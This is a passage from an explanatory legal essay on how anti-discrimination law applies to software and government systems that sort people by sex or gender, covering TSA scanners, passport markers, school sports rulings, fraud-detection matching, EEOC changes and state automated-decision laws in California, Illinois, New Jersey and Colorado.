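The drivers can cite *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), in which the California Supreme Court held that car washes and nightclubs broke the Unruh Act by giving women discounts. The companies can answer that some women feel unsafe alone in a car with a man they don't know, a concern that doesn't arise at a car wash. The drivers would reply that the features treat each driver according to his sex rather than his record.

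None of these suits was about software that guessed a person's gender. Suppose a women's networking app asks each new user for a selfie and rejects anyone whose face its software labels male. It will turn away some transgender women, and if its errors resemble those reported in *Gender Shades*, it will also reject darker-skinned women more often than lighter-skinned ones. In California, both groups could rely on a clause in the Unruh Act that covers characteristics a business perceives a person to have. The app could not defend itself by showing that the software was mistaken, which remains an open defense for employers under Title VII. It would also have trouble justifying its women-only rule, since a man could argue under *Koire* that a business open to the public may not exclude him either.

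## What limits apply when government systems sort people by gender?

A state or city agency that sorts people by gender must comply with the Equal Protection Clause as well as the statutes. Courts hold federal agencies to much the same standard under the Fifth Amendment. Agencies use gender data, often with software, to verify identity, pay benefits and screen travelers.

*Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State* (Waldman, 2023) describes two kinds of system. A data-matching system compares two sets of records to check whether they describe the same person, and it can fail a transgender person because the records disagree. A data-mining system learns patterns from old data and applies them to new people. It can fail a transgender person because their body or history differs from the examples it learned from.

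### The scanner with two buttons

Airport body scanners bounce radio waves off a traveler to find objects under clothing. For years the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, used scanners that needed to know the traveler's gender:

1. An officer looked at the traveler and pressed a button for male or female.
2. The machine scanned the traveler's body.
3. Software compared the scan with the body it expected for that gender and marked any difference on a generic outline of a person.
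4. An officer searched the marked area by hand.

Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary scholar of technology design, set off the alarm at Detroit's airport. According to Waldman, Costanza-Chock's breasts were too pronounced for the "male" data, and their groin did not fit the "female" data. The choice of button would therefore have changed only the place the officer searched:

| Officer presses | Chest | Groin |
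|---|---|---|
| Male | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Female | Not flagged | Flagged |

If an officer mistook a man for a woman, pressing the other button would clear him. For Costanza-Chock neither button was right.

In March 2022 the TSA announced new scanner software that does not need a gender button, and said it expected fewer alarms in sensitive areas of the body. Software with a single setting has to treat a wider range of bodies as ordinary. The change suggests that the agency never needed the traveler's gender for its purpose, which was to find weapons.

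Gender still matters elsewhere at the checkpoint, because officers compare travelers with their documents. In her dissent in *Trump v. Orr* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about passports, Justice Jackson described how TSA officers gave Zaya Perysian invasive pat-downs to confirm her gender because she looked female but her passport had a male marker.

### A claim form marked "female"

Toby P., a transgender man in Colorado, suffered a serious injury at work. His employer ticked "Female" on the state's workers' compensation form, which matched his personnel file, but other state databases listed him as male. The state's fraud-detection software compared the records and denied his claim. When Waldman wrote, Toby had spent seven months on the problem, made twenty-five phone calls and refiled sixteen forms, and still had no money.

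The story relies mainly on Toby's account, including his belief that the gender markers caused the denial. But matching software often makes this kind of mistake. In 2013, Michigan introduced an automated fraud system for unemployment insurance that wrongly accused most of the nearly 50,000 people it flagged. The state took money from their wages and bank accounts.

### Too little law, or too much?

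Sonia Katyal and Jessica Jung argue in *The Gender Panopticon* (2021) that designers build the erasure of transgender and non-binary people into their software. In their account, binary gender categories and surveillance make each other worse. Software with only two gender categories cannot represent a non-binary person, so when it monitors people's faces or bodies, it treats that person as an anomaly and a suspect.

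Katyal and Jung concentrate on private companies and blame gaps in privacy law, which they think gives people too little control over their gender and their personal information. Waldman accepts much of their account of the technology but thinks that in government the law itself does much of the damage. His evidence includes more than 12,000 forms that he collected from state agency websites, contracts he obtained through public records requests, and interviews with lawyers and officials. He traces the data through three stages:

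- **Collection.** Statutes require agencies to record sex or gender, often to verify identity or prevent fraud. The civil servants who design the forms usually rely on what seems like common sense and offer two boxes, and later versions copy the earlier ones.
- **Sharing.** Agreements between agencies and between states require them to exchange records in a common format. An agency that wants access to the shared data has to use the same categories as everyone else.
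- **Use.** Agencies buy software to save money, so they favor tools that work for most people. Trade secrecy then stops outsiders from examining the tools, and privacy reviews can become a formality.

Adding an "X" option to one form may not help much if other government systems don't accept it. Suppose a state lets Alex, who is non-binary, choose "X" on a driver's license, but the unemployment office accepts only "M" or "F". If the office's software checks Alex's claim against the license, it will find a mismatch that did not exist when both records listed the same wrong gender.

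Waldman's argument is strongest for data collection and sharing, where he can point to statutes and contracts, and weaker for the two boxes on the form. By his own account, a statute may require a question about sex but leave the answer choices to the form's designer, whose assumptions then shape the form as much as the law does. Katyal and Jung could say that better legal protection would have stopped the designer from offering only two choices. The two explanations are compatible, since a legislature can order agencies to collect gender data and also fail to protect the people the data describes.

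Waldman would let government agencies collect gender data only where necessary and only for purposes that help include people of all genders. The TSA's old scanner would fail the necessity condition. Some scholars want governments to stop recording gender altogether, but Waldman would still allow it because an agency may need the data to detect discrimination or provide health care.

### Passports after the executive order

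President Trump's Executive Order 14168, issued in January 2025, defines sex as male or female and explicitly instructs federal agencies to use those two categories. It also directs officials to make passports, visas and Global Entry cards reflect the holder's sex under that definition, according to *Executive Order on Women and Gender* (2025) by AILA, an association of immigration lawyers.

Sex markers first appeared on passports in 1976, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reports. Jackson's dissent sets out how the rules for transgender applicants changed later:

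| Period | What an applicant needed for a marker matching their gender identity |
|---|---|
| 1992 to 2010 | Evidence of surgery |
| 2010 to 2021 | A doctor's certificate of treatment for gender transition |
| 2021 to January 2025 | The applicant's own choice |
| From January 22, 2025 | Not available on new passports |

The "X" marker was available only in the third period. Ashton Orr, a transgender man, and other passport holders sued over the new policy, and a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked it for many applicants. On November 6, 2025, the Supreme Court let the government enforce the policy while the case continues.

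In a short, unsigned order, the majority compared showing a person's sex at birth to showing their country of birth, reasoning that in both cases the government is only "attesting to a historical fact without subjecting anyone to differential treatment." It also thought the challengers had not shown that the policy's only purpose was to harm an unpopular group.

Jackson, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, answered that a passport exists to identify the person carrying it. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that airport officers had accused Orr of using a fake passport when his had a female marker. The marker matched his sex at birth but made him harder to identify. The government argued that gender identity isn't a meaningful basis for identification and that the injunction forced it to misrepresent people's sex to other countries. On the second point, Jackson noted that the government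 was letting transgender people use their old passports until they expired.

Her argument about identification is persuasive, but the evidence comes from a handful of travelers and can't show how often officers make this mistake. The majority compares sex at birth to country of birth. An agency can print a citizen's birthplace on a passport, but it could not deny the citizen unemployment benefits for having been born in Mexico without a very strong justification. So even if the comparison holds, the order supports recording sex at birth but doesn't decide what an agency may do with that information.

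The ruling was also provisional. As of September 2026, the case was back in the trial court, and the two sides expected to exchange evidence until at least spring 2027, according to the *Orr v. Trump* page of the ACLU, which represents the challengers.

Meanwhile, the policy will produce more conflicting records. An adult's passport lasts ten years, so some passports with self-chosen markers will remain valid until early 2035. A transgender woman who renews hers in 2027 will get an "M", while her state driver's license may still show "F". Any software that compares the two will find a mismatch that the government's rules created.

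### What the Court decided about school sports

West Virginia's 2021 law keeps "biological" males off girls' and women's school teams. It affected a transgender girl, known in court papers as B.P.J., who was about to enter middle school and wanted to run cross-country. She took puberty blockers and later estrogen, so she never went through male puberty. The Supreme Court decided her case together with a challenge to a similar law in Idaho.

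In *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* (2026), all nine justices agreed that B.P.J.'s Title IX claim failed, because the statute's regulations allow separate sports teams for each sex. They split six to three on the constitutional question. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that the challenged laws classified students by biological sex and were therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny. The laws survived because they were substantially related to safety and fair competition.

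B.P.J. argued that these reasons did not apply to girls like her. Kavanaugh replied that a state may rely on a sex classification that works in general, even if it does not fit every person. He allowed an exception if the state's reasons do not apply to "an especially large subclass" of the people the law covers. He also stressed that sports are unusual, and wrote that in employment and education, equal protection may often require the government to treat people without regard to their sex.

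Citing *Skrmetti*, the majority said the laws did not classify by transgender status, because the laws excluded every student recorded as male, whatever the student's gender identity. By contrast, a mixed team that barred all transgender students would be "a distinct transgender classification", since the sex of the other players would no longer matter. Kavanaugh did not decide how strictly a court should review such a rule, because he thought the sports laws would pass either test. Justices Thomas, Alito and Barrett have already said they would apply only rational basis review.

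The Congressional Research Service warns that because the appeals courts remain divided, the same rule could be upheld in one part of the country and struck down in another. A case about transgender people in the military may give the Supreme Court another chance to settle the question. In November 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend its June ruling in that case while the administration seeks Supreme Court review, according to the National Center for LGBTQ Rights' *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration's Bid*.

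Justice Gorsuch joined the majority and explained why he saw no conflict with *Bostock*. He distinguished whether sex was one cause of a decision from whether the statute treats such a decision as discrimination. Firing someone partly because of sex plainly counts as discrimination under Title VII, but putting students on separate teams because of sex does not under Title IX. So B.P.J. could lose even though her sex was a reason for her exclusion.

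Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, agreed with that account of *Bostock*. She added that a school would still violate Title IX if it expelled students for being transgender, and she did not think the majority had suggested otherwise.

She dissented on the constitutional claim because no court had decided whether girls who never went through male puberty have an athletic advantage. She thought earlier cases made that question important. For example, Virginia could not keep all women out of its military college just because most women would not want to attend or could not meet its demands. She quoted the scholar Mary Anne Case, who found that nearly every sex classification the Court struck down in the late twentieth century was "overwhelmingly, though not perfectly, accurate."

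Jackson wrote separately that "sex" in Title IX might cover more than sex at birth. She gave the example of a school that penalizes a transgender woman for being aggressive. The school is holding her to a stereotype about women, so her sex at birth does not fully explain the penalty.

### A fraud score that uses recorded sex

Suppose a state's unemployment office trains a model to predict fraud. In the office's records, 3% of men and 2% of women filed false claims, so the model adds points to the risk score of anyone recorded as male. Claimants with high scores wait months for their money.

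This is a sex classification, so the state would have to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. Preventing fraud is an important aim, but sex is a poor predictor of fraud, because 97% of men get the extra points despite doing nothing wrong. The Supreme Court rejected stronger evidence in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a challenge to an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men at 21. The state showed that police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving, but the Court found the connection between sex and drunk driving too weak to justify the law.

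The state could cite *B.P.J.* for the principle that a classification doesn't have to be right about everyone. But that case relied on physical differences that both sides accepted, and filing a false claim doesn't depend on height or strength, so the state would probably lose. It could also remove sex from the model without losing much accuracy, since the difference between men and women is so small.

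Dana, a transgender woman whose record says "male", might argue that the office should exempt her because transgender women commit fraud no more often than other women. That argument is weak under *B.P.J.*, because the majority in that case did not require exceptions for small subgroups, and transgender women are a very small part of the group recorded as male. Dana would do better to challenge the use of sex altogether, as any man could. If she won, the office would have to drop the extra points for everyone, and the sex in her record would no longer matter.

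The result could be different if an agency used recorded sex for a medical purpose. A public clinic could send prostate test reminders to patients recorded as male, and the physical difference would justify the rule. But a transgender woman recorded as female would miss the reminder, so the clinic would do better to record which organs its patients have.

### A flag for markers that disagree

Now suppose the office removes sex from the score but checks whether each claimant's sex marker is the same in two databases. If the markers differ, the software denies the claim as possible fraud. Of 100,000 claimants, 500 are transgender:

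| Claimants | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 500 | 300 |
| Other people whose records contain an error | 180 | 180 |
| Impostors who entered the wrong sex | 20 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 99,300 | 0 |

Only 4% of the flags involve an impostor. A transgender claimant has a 60% chance of losing benefits, about 300 times the chance for everyone else.

Even so, a constitutional challenge would be difficult. Unlike the mixed team's ban on all transgender students, the rule flags 200 people who are not transgender and misses 200 who are. After *Skrmetti*, a court could easily conclude that the software sorts people by whether their records agree, and apply rational basis review. The office would probably pass that test, since a wrong marker is sometimes a sign of an impostor.

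Toby could argue, like the job applicant whose form and license disagreed, that his records would have matched if his sex at birth had been different. But that argument comes from *Bostock*, which the Supreme Court has not extended to the Equal Protection Clause. The state could respond, as the employer could, that a consistency check treats both sexes alike, and cite *Skrmetti* for the point that a rule can mention sex without classifying people by it.

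He could also try to prove that officials wanted to catch transgender people. An email proposing the check for that reason would be strong evidence. Showing that officials knew about the 300 denials would not be enough under *Feeney*, but if the office kept the check after learning how few impostors it caught, it would have trouble explaining why.

If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the majority opinion in *B.P.J.* might even help Toby. Transgender people who filed honest claims make up 60% of those flagged, which looks like the "especially large subclass" that Kavanaugh mentioned. The state would then have to explain why it denies their claims when it could ask for a photograph or another document.

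The law would be less settled if the office targeted transgender people directly, for example by denying every claim from someone whose records showed a gender transition while ignoring all other mismatches. That would be much closer to the mixed-team example, and the outcome might depend on which appeals court heard the case.

Toby may have a better claim under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which does not depend on gender. It generally requires a state to give people notice and a fair chance to respond before it takes away benefits they are entitled to. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let people whom Michigan had accused of fraud through automated software pursue a due process claim against state officials. Toby could make the same argument if the office denied his benefits without telling him which records disagreed or letting him explain. He would not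 have to prove why the markers differed or persuade a judge that being transgender is related to sex.

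## Who enforces these rights now, and do state laws fill the gaps?

Congress has not changed Title VII's ban on sex discrimination since *Bostock*, but the EEOC, which enforces it, now does much less for transgender workers. These workers can still sue without the agency's help. Some state laws also protect them more explicitly, though these laws differ on whether they cover gender identity, mistaken labels and automated tools.

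### What the EEOC stopped doing

A worker who wants to sue under Title VII must first file a complaint, called a charge, with the EEOC. The agency can investigate, demand the employer's records, try to settle the dispute or bring a lawsuit itself. In 2025 it cut back on investigating transgender workers' charges. That July it told its staff they could resume processing charges about hiring, firing or promotion, the decisions closest to the firings in *Bostock*, but with extra review.

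An LGBTQ+ advocacy group sued over the change, and a federal judge in Maryland dismissed the case in June 2026. The judge called the shift "deeply troubling" but beyond the court's control, according to Law360's *Challenge To 'Troubling' EEOC Trans Bias Shift Dismissed*. Federal courts rarely order an agency to pursue particular cases, since agencies have limited staff and must choose among complaints.

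The EEOC has also withdrawn its 2024 guidance on harassment. According to Manatt's *EEOC Eliminates 2024 Harassment Guidance*, the document was the agency's first on the subject in 25 years. It counted sexual orientation and gender identity as part of sex, and it covered harassment based on a mistaken belief about someone's traits. Several state attorneys general sued, objecting that it required employers to use workers' preferred pronouns and to let transgender workers use restrooms that match their gender identity. A federal court struck down the gender identity provisions in 2025.

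On January 22, 2026, the commissioners voted two to one to rescind the whole document. Chair Andrea Lucas and Commissioner Brittany Panuccio cited the definition of sex in Executive Order 14168. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal voted no and asked to postpone the vote until the public could comment. The majority's reliance on the order accounts for its opposition to the passages on gender identity, but not for the agency's decision to drop its advice on mistaken beliefs, which applied equally to a Sikh worker whom colleagues mistook for a Muslim.

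Lucas said that the vote did not give employers license to harass anyone and that federal law and Supreme Court precedent "remain firmly in place." She is right about the law, because the guidance never bound the courts. But an employer that mistreats transgender staff now has less reason to expect an investigation.

The EEOC has always brought only a small share of discrimination cases itself. Littler (2026) counted about 97 agency lawsuits on substantive issues in the year that ended on September 30, while workers file tens of thousands of charges a year. For someone rejected by software, losing the EEOC's investigation probably matters more than losing the small chance of a lawsuit by the agency, because the EEOC can demand an employer's data before anyone has sued.

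### Suing without the agency

The EEOC can delay a private suit but cannot block it. After 180 days, a worker can generally ask for a letter giving permission to sue, and then has 90 days to file.

Transgender workers continue to win early rulings. Lillian Bernier sued Turbocam, a Christian-owned company in New Hampshire, over a health plan that excluded gender-affirming care. International Business Times UK's *Federal Judge Keeps Transgender Discrimination Case Against Christian-Owned Firm Alive* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed her disability claim but let her Title VII claim proceed. *Lange* does not bind judges in New Hampshire. Golden reports that the transgender man suing the EEOC itself also won an early ruling, because the judge found his account of a hostile work environment under Lucas's leadership plausible.

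Neither case decides whether the employer broke the law. Both plaintiffs also had an advantage that an applicant rejected by software lacks, which is that they knew what their employers had done. Bernier could read her plan's exclusion. What a rejected applicant has to find out depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the applicant needs to learn |
|---|---|
| The model used recorded sex | Whether it received a sex field, and how the score changes without it |
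| The software assigned the wrong gender | What label it assigned, and which decision used the label |
| A neutral input stood in for sex | Which input lowered the score, and whether the employer chose it or knew about it |
| The tool rejects more transgender people | Selection rates for transgender people and for everyone else |

At the start, a plaintiff only has to allege enough facts to make her claim plausible. A judge can then order the employer to hand over records she could use to prove it. But the employer often has the facts she needs to make the claim plausible in the first place. Derek Mobley could point to more than a hundred rejections through one company's software, but someone who applied for a single billing job has only one rejection and perhaps a form email.

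A worker also has only 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 days in a state with its own enforcement agency, and rejected applicants may not learn within that time that software was involved. State laws can help by protecting more people, or by requiring employers to tell applicants about the software.

### California, Illinois and New Jersey

California's employment regulations on automated decisions took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing ban on job discrimination to any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making" about one. Their examples include software that analyzes facial expressions, word choice or voice in online interviews. The regulations prohibit employers from using an automated system or selection criterion that discriminates on a protected basis. Such a criterion can be a "proxy", defined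 as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act."

The regulations do not specify how close the correlation must be, and a purely statistical reading could exclude an obvious proxy. In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the word "women's" appeared on 100 women's résumés and no men's. Everyone who used the word was a woman, but because 900 women never used it, the correlation between using it and being a woman is only about 0.23, where 1 is perfect. A court would do better to also consider what share of the people who use the word are women.

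California also makes evidence of "anti-bias testing", or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defense. This could make it less useful to keep test results secret, as Workday did by claiming attorney-client privilege, because an employer generally cannot use favorable results as a defense while withholding the tests from the other side.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on January 1, 2026, bars employers from using artificial intelligence in hiring, promotion or discipline in a way that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination". The words "has the effect" mean that a worker does not need to show intent. The rule refers to "employees", but it also lists recruitment and hiring, so a court would probably apply it to applicants too. The amendment also bars employers from using "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". This does little for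 women, who live in the same neighborhoods as men, though it might help gay applicants who live in a well-known gay neighborhood. Employers must also give notice when they use AI for these decisions.

New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that explain how disparate impact applies under its Law Against Discrimination, including to automated hiring tools. An employer whose practice disproportionately harms a protected group must show that the practice is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest". This standard is stricter than the Justice Department's June 2026 reading of Title VII, which would allow a practice that is merely helpful. The New Jersey rules also cover housing and lending, where federal agencies have been removing or rewriting disparate impact rules.

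Colorado has passed two acts on automated decisions. The table compares them with the other states' laws and with Title VII:

| Law | Names gender identity? | Covers perceived traits? | Addresses proxies or automated tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | No | Courts disagree | No |
| California | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Illinois | Yes, as part of "sexual orientation" | Yes | AI tools, and ZIP codes as a proxy |
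| New Jersey | Yes | Yes, for gender identity and sexual orientation | Automated tools |
| Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | No, but includes any trait that other laws protect | Yes | AI tools |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Lists no traits | Depends on other state law | Automated tools |

A law that names gender identity avoids many of the arguments about *Bostock*. Alex, who is non-binary, would not have to base a claim on the hypothetical of having been recorded as male at birth. California's employment rules define gender identity to include "neither male nor female", so an employer who rejects Alex for being non-binary violates the law directly. A lawyer could also compare selection rates for transgender applicants with everyone else's without first persuading a judge that the law recognizes them as a group. Maria, the bisexual applicant, is also covered because all three states define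 sexual orientation to include bisexuality. But their definitions do not mention asexuality, so an asexual applicant may still not be covered.

The state laws also help Nora, whose pay fell because software labeled her male. California's statute includes "a perception that the person has any of those characteristics" among its listed traits, and Illinois defines unlawful discrimination as treatment based on a person's "actual or perceived" traits. Under these laws, as under the proposed Equality Act, a court would probably attribute the software's label to the employer.

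None of this helps someone in a state without similar protections. Many states do not name gender identity in their employment laws, and in 2025 Iowa became the first state to remove it from its civil rights act. Even in California, where the law names non-binary people, small numbers remain a problem in a statistical case.

### Colorado's first act

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people based on their "actual or perceived" traits. The bill named sex but not gender identity or sexual orientation. But it also covered any other classification protected by state or federal law, and Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act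 lists both.

The act would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. A company using a high-risk system also had to:

- run a program to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination
- assess each system's impact at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial change
- tell people before the system helped decide about them
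- give anyone it turned down the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and a chance to appeal

A developer that discovered its system had probably caused discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

The yearly assessments might have mattered most for proxies that nobody chose. An employer can now say that it did not know its model penalized LGBT volunteering. A duty to look for foreseeable discrimination every year and record the findings would have made that harder to claim, and the report could have become evidence that the employer knowingly kept the penalty. But an assessment that compared only men with women would have missed the penalty.

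The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). They postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he may have been ahead of his time. Polis said he wanted the least regulation that would achieve the best outcome.

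### What Colorado will require from January 2027

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty of care, the risk program and the impact assessments. It applies when an automated system's output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants. Suppose Tess, a transgender woman in Colorado, applies to the hospital chain for a billing job, and its software ranks her too low for a recruiter to see her:

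1. Before using the software on her application, the hospital has to tell her about it, though a prominent notice near the application form is enough.
2. If the hospital rejects her on February 1, 2027, it has until March 3 to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language.
3. If she asks, it must name the software and its developer and list the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied that information.
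4. She can then ask how to correct inaccurate data, and ask for a person with authority to reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

Tess might learn in March that the software used records of former names or prescriptions. She would then have until November 28 to file a federal charge. She still would not know how much those records lowered her score or how other transgender applicants did, and the hospital may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. But she could allege much more than she could with only a form email.

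The right to correct data applies more clearly to recorded sex than to inferred gender. Tess could probably have the hospital fix an outdated "M" copied from an old license. But the hospital does not have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", and it could call a "male" label produced from her video a prediction. She could respond that a gender label is a factual claim about her, whatever method produced it. The statute does not resolve this dispute. An employer that adopts the federal definition of sex might also deny that either label is wrong.

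Human review could help more, because the reviewer must consider the available evidence and may not simply accept the software's output. If the software counted a changed first name as a sign of fraud, a person could quickly understand the explanation. But Tess may have to tell the reviewer that she is transgender, which she might have preferred to keep from a prospective employer.

The replacement also leaves out several kinds of decision that cause trouble for queer people:

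- **Identity checks.** The act excludes technology used to prevent fraud, including identity verification. Toby P., the transgender man whose injury claim Colorado's fraud software denied, would probably get no explanation under it. The 2024 act exempted some anti-fraud software too, but not if the software was a substantial factor in an important decision.
- **Advertising.** A woman who never sees a job ad has no right to find out why.
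- **Medical care.** Most of the act does not apply to health care providers in the state, except when they act as employers. Tess's application is covered, but a clinic's use of a sex field in a kidney formula is not.

Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to all of these, because using software is no defense. The replacement makes clear that both the developer and the company using its system can be liable under that law, each according to its share of the fault. The developer is generally responsible only if the company used the system as intended. A contract that makes one pay for the other's discrimination is void, so a developer can't use its standard terms to make the hospital pay for the developer's fault.

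People cannot sue over a missing notice or explanation, because the act leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, which is too little to check many employers.

The department published draft rules on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies would get the final rules only shortly before January 1. The attorney general had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw wanted at least twelve months to comply or a binding grace period.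 The complaint about timing is reasonable, but a focus on intentional violations would leave out the most likely failure affecting applicants, which is that an employer never checks whether it owes anyone an explanation.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which are separate from the employment regulations, start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (DLA Piper, 2026) notes that, unlike Colorado's act, they let people opt out of automated decisions unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer. A hospital whose software hides four-fifths of applicants from recruiters has arguably replaced human judgment for those applicants. If recruiters read every application with a score attached, only Colorado's act would clearly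 apply.

### The federal case against state rules

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado over the 2024 act on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, which according to the National Law Review was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order. xAI argued that the act would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to change their models' output to match the state's preferred views. That argument is more plausible for a chatbot that answers political questions than for a score used to rank billing clerks.

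The Justice Department relied on the Equal Protection Clause. It argued that the act would have made developers "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). The department assumed, as it did in its later opinion on Title VII, that developers liable for unequal results would adjust those results by sex or race.

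The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This made the act easier to challenge, because the department could argue that Colorado was permitting discrimination in one direction only.

The argument is weaker against the rest of the act, which covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. A developer can also reduce many disparities without looking at anyone's sex, for example by no longer treating a changed first name as a warning sign. Most changes that would help transgender applicants are of this kind, since they remove a penalty without giving anyone extra points.

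No court ruled on these arguments. Colorado temporarily agreed not to enforce the act against xAI, and on April 27 a magistrate judge suspended the case's deadlines, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports. The legislature then repealed most of what the suit attacked, and EPIC expected that some or all of the claims might become moot.

The department could make a similar argument against the Illinois and New Jersey rules, which also forbid discriminatory effects. In employment cases, however, Title VII expressly leaves state discrimination laws in force unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The department would have to show that a state's rule forces employers to favor one sex, which would be hard to prove when employers could comply by dropping an irrelevant input.

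The federal campaign against state AI laws has continued since Colorado repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination. In July 2026 the administration put forward a proposal against such laws that still singled out the Colorado ban, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images. A judge refused to block that law in September, and xAI appealed. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company lost mainly because it had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, so the ruling gives little indication of how a challenge to a discrimination law would fare.

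Congress could do more than the courts, but by early December 2026 it had passed no general override of state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. On its face, that wording would not cover California's employment regulations, which govern how employers use software. It might cover Colorado's requirement that developers document their systems for customers. An employer would get much of the information Tess needs from that documentation.

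*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would also override state AI laws. Its effect on discrimination claims would depend on whether "AI laws" included general civil rights statutes. California's ban on gender identity discrimination long predates its rules on automated systems and applies to decisions made by managers as well as by ranking models. If Congress displaced only the rules written for AI, Alex could still sue in California and Tess in Colorado, but Tess would lose the notice telling her that software had helped reject her.
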